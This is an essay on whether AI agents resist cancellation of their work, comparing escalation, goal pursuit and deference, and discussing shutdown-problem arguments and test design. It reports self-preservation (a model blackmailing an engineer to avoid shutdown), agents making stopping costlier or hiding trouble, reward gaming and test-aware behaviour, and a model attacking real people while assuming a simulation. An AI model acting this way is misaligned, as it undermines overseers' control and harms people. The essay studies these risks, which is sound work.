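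An agent would need a self-image that failure could damage before it could protect one, and the nearest thing it has is the character it plays. A prompt that describes the agent as the brilliant architect who designed the billing system gives it more to defend than one that describes it as a maintenance contractor. GPT-4o's opinions did move further towards an essay's position when it had supposedly chosen to write the essay, though ordinary text prediction could explain that. The motive could also favour stopping if post-training has produced an assistant that takes correction well, since that character would protect its image by stopping promptly. Clearing the record removes the agent's earlier decisions, but a sentence in the prompt about having designed the system will still influence every copy that reads it.

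Nobody knows whether a model feels anything when someone throws its work away. It could still act as people do after a loss, because it has learned from text how they act. Models can do this without being given a special role, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when they held on to a part-filled net for too long in the fishing game. But a model does need information about how much went into the work. An agent with a cleared record and a folder of half-written code can't tell whether the code took 9 hours or 90, unless the files show it. If the handover note mentions the 90 hours, a new copy of the agent could react to the loss just as the original could.

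An agent has no professional reputation to lose, but developers grade its work during training, and some models reason about the grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports on the company's older o3 model during training to improve its abilities. In tests of its conduct, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested in this way rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests.

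An agent that wants to please a grader has a reason to resist cancellation if it expects credit only for finished work, much like a manager who must answer for results, but it has a reason to stop if it expects credit for good judgement. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes a related experiment with 97 analytical tasks, in which agents should stop if a prerequisite has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first got 23 per cent of these stopping decisions right. It got 79 per cent right when the instructions counted a justified stop as completing the task and gave no credit for wrongly carrying on, but its score for continuing when it should fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Twelve of the 13 agents still got no more than half of the stopping decisions right. The agents were deciding for themselves whether to stop, so their failures show persistence rather than resistance to cancellation, and they might have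 stopped at once on a manager's order. If a model has learned a habit from grading, every copy of the model has it, and clearing the record doesn't undo it.

Motives tied to career and income carry over badly from human managers to agents. A manager whose project closes may lose a salary, but the model behind a cancelled agent can begin another job a minute later. Cancelling a project and shutting down a model are separate decisions, so an agent has something like a career at stake only if the order also threatens the model. The Claude 4 models that blackmailed a fictional engineer were facing their own shutdown, not the end of a project. A role can give an agent a career to protect, as it did when o4-mini played a vice president with stock options, but the motive lasts only as long as the role stays in the prompt.

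The influence of colleagues has a closer counterpart in agents, which often work in teams with people and other agents. People persist more when someone else has put in effort, and an agent's record might include messages from a tester who has spent a week preparing for the new billing system. These messages probably matter more here than the role in the prompt. If an operator clears one agent's record, its teammates' next messages can renew the pressure to continue. When the teammates are copies of one model, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since they are likely to share the same mistakes. Two copies of o4-mini deciding together almost always escalated.

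Institutional momentum carries over most directly, because much of it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Suppose the agent has moved a third of the company's customers to the new billing software. Stopping means moving them back, whatever role the prompt describes and whichever copy of the agent is doing the work. This is a sound reason to continue, like the closing-down costs of a railway, so an agent that points it out to the manager isn't resisting cancellation. But an agent could also deliberately make stopping more expensive by moving customers earlier than the plan required, just as a manager can sign long contracts before the board loses patience.

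An operator who clears an agent's record to weaken its attachment to a project can also erase the order to stop. A fresh copy that finds a half-finished system and a list of remaining tasks may then resume the work, which would look like defiance even though the copy never saw the order.

### Three accounts of an agent told to stop

An agent facing cancellation might escalate its commitment, as people sometimes do. It might also resist because stopping would prevent it from achieving its goal. Or it might defer to whoever is entitled to cancel, whether or not it agrees with the order.

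In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the usual argument that a goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. For a wide range of goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, so it is likely to try to keep running, for example by avoiding shutdown. The same reasoning applies to a cancelled project, and it doesn't depend on how much work the agent has already done. An agent that wants the billing software finished has a reason to prevent the cancellation, even if nobody plans to switch the agent off.

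Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will block its own shutdown. The agent can block a shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

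Thorstad makes two main objections. First, agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might serve one goal and damage another, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. Second, a request to stop changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly and because carrying on would now go against someone's expressed wishes. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something nasty it has found on a walk, but drops it when its owner asks.

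His paper is about shutting down an AI system that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, where a request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong. An order to cancel a billing project is much weaker evidence, since the manager may just have found a cheaper package. The agent may also be confident that the manager is wrong. The point about respecting people's wishes still applies, and an agent that gives those wishes enough weight will defer.

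The accounts make different predictions about three jobs, each worth 100 units once finished. Suppose each job has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently in every remaining hour. With n hours left, the chance of finishing is 0.99ⁿ, so carrying on is worth 100 × 0.99ⁿ units to an agent that cares only about the result.

| Job | Hours done | Hours left | Value of carrying on | Escalation predicts | Goal pursuit predicts | Deference predicts |
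|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | 90 | 10 | 90 | More resistance than on the short job | Strong resistance | None |
| Short | 10 | 10 | 90 | Less resistance than on the nearly finished job | Equally strong resistance | None |
| Long | 90 | 90 | 40 | Less resistance than on the nearly finished job | Weaker resistance | None |

If resisting would lose the agent 50 units, for instance by damaging its other goals, goal pursuit would lead it to resist cancellation of the nearly finished and short jobs but accept cancellation of the long one. Escalation doesn't predict whether the agent would resist more on the long job than on the short one, because the long job has more work already done but worse prospects. A fourth job with 10 hours done and 90 left would be a better comparison for the long job.

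The nearly finished job is 90 per cent complete and the short job only 50 per cent, so a completion effect could be mistaken for a sunk-cost effect. A researcher could avoid this by making both jobs half complete with 10 hours left, and having one take 90 hours to get that far because of a slow test server that the company has since replaced.

An agent that defers to the manager stops on every job, though it may argue first. It also has to work out who is entitled to cancel. If an order arrives from an unknown account, the agent might pause to check it, and an observer could mistake the check for stalling. If no agent resists, the result is hard to interpret, because an agent might be attached to its work but not strongly enough to disobey, so the test needs conditions under which at least some agents resist.

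According to Thorstad, some models in recent experiments kept working after a notice to stop, and clearer instructions mostly eliminated this behavior. This suggests that the cause was unclear priority between instructions more than attachment to the work. He doesn't mention any variation in how much work the models had already done, so these results can't distinguish escalation of commitment from goal pursuit.

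Varying when the order to stop arrives isn't enough to show whether work already done makes an agent resist it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, told agents to halt after either their first or their second command, but the agents told later had both more work done and less left to do. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web-browsing agents partway through a task, by default after 60 per cent as many actions as an uninterrupted run took. The interruptions added to the request, corrected it or withdrew some of its details, but never cancelled it, and the researchers measured whether the agents went on to succeed.

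### If the work is saved

The predictions for goal pursuit assume that the manager ends the project for good. Suppose instead that the manager deletes the work and another team will certainly restart the job from nothing. The agent then has to compare its own chance of success with that of a team that must repeat every hour. On the nearly finished job, the agent's chance is 0.99¹⁰ (about 90%) and the other team's is 0.99¹⁰⁰ (about 37%). If the manager saves the work and the other team resumes where the agent stopped, the two chances are the same.

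| Job | Gain from carrying on if the project ends for good | If the manager deletes the work and a team starts again | If the manager saves the work and a team resumes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Short | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Long | 40 | 24 | 0 |

If cancellation means deleting the work, an agent has more reason to resist it on a job with 90 hours of work behind it than on a short one, because losing that work makes the job less likely to be finished. A researcher could easily mistake this for escalation of commitment. To rule out this other explanation, the researcher has to tell the agent either that the project has ended for good or that someone will save the work and resume it. Saving the work isn't enough, because the job will still go unfinished if nobody resumes it.

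Escalation might continue even when the work is saved, depending on its cause. An agent that acts as if it hates waste should mostly give in, because nothing is wasted. An agent defending its earlier decision might still resist, since the order to stop may imply that it chose badly. In the waste-free experiments, people persisted even though the earlier effort was useful whether or not they continued. If an agent with saved work still resisted more on the nearly finished job than on the short one, a wish to see the job done couldn't explain the difference. A wish to finish it personally couldn't either, because 10 hours remain on both. A deferential agent should stop whether or not anyone saves the work.

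The right remedy depends on whether an agent resists cancellation because of escalation or because it is pursuing its goal. Giving the agent a summary that leaves out its past effort should weaken escalation, but the summary would still contain the goal. Thorstad discusses a remedy for goal pursuit by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one simple game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends play from two moves to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects more coins. An agent trained by this method chooses between the short and long game at random, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad thinks this gives up too much performance if agents would have stopped when asked anyway.

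### Human evidence and direct tests

The best reason to use the human evidence is that it helps researchers choose which conditions to test. Ten yes-or-no features of a scenario produce 1,024 combinations, and research on people helps narrow them down. It suggests varying whether the agent made the original decision, whether anyone else has put in effort, and whether the reason for cancelling implies that the agent made a mistake. Without this guidance, a researcher might give a model one plain case, find no escalation and stop there. In the field cases, software managers often hid trouble from the people who could end their projects, so a test should check an agent's progress reports as well as whether it stops.

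The best objection to using the human studies as guidance is that they add little once someone has tested the agent. Suppose one reader, impressed by the human studies, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular agent resists cancellation more as its work builds up. Another reader ignores those studies and says 10 per cent. Both then see a test result that is ten times as likely if the agent behaves this way as if it doesn't. They should move to 81 and 53 per cent. A second independent result of the same strength should move them to 98 and 92 per cent, and their initial disagreement would then hardly matter.

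### Models that suspect a test

Direct tests are less decisive if models suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test.

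A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's audit, awareness of a test was judged to have shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, but that the company said little about the direction or size of the effect.

A model's suspicions about a test can make it look either better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

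*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had more effect than the plain statement in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

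In a cancellation test, a model will probably stop if it thinks someone is checking its obedience, but it may carry on if it thinks the test is about determination. Its suspicion could also change with the amount of work done, in a way that would look just like escalation. If a 90-hour record looks more like a real job than a 10-hour one, the model might obey in the short version because it suspects a test and resist in the long version because it doesn't.

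Bad behaviour is informative even when a model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, an agent that secretly continues a cancelled job in a test is a concern whatever it believed, while an agent that stops is only mildly reassuring.

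If the model treated the scenario as a possible test, and this made the result only twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, instead of ten times as likely, the two readers would end up at 46 and 18 per cent. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model treated every version that way. The readers' starting points would then matter much more, which weakens the case against using human evidence. The human evidence itself would be no stronger, and there is little direct evidence that people resist cancellation more after investing more.

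Records of ordinary use could help. When a company runs out of budget and stops hundreds of agents' jobs on the same afternoon, it creates the same kind of natural experiment as a firm that closes a whole division, and a researcher could compare the agents in the same way. Even then, some agents might treat the order as part of a test, much as Mythos 5 treated its real targets as simulated.
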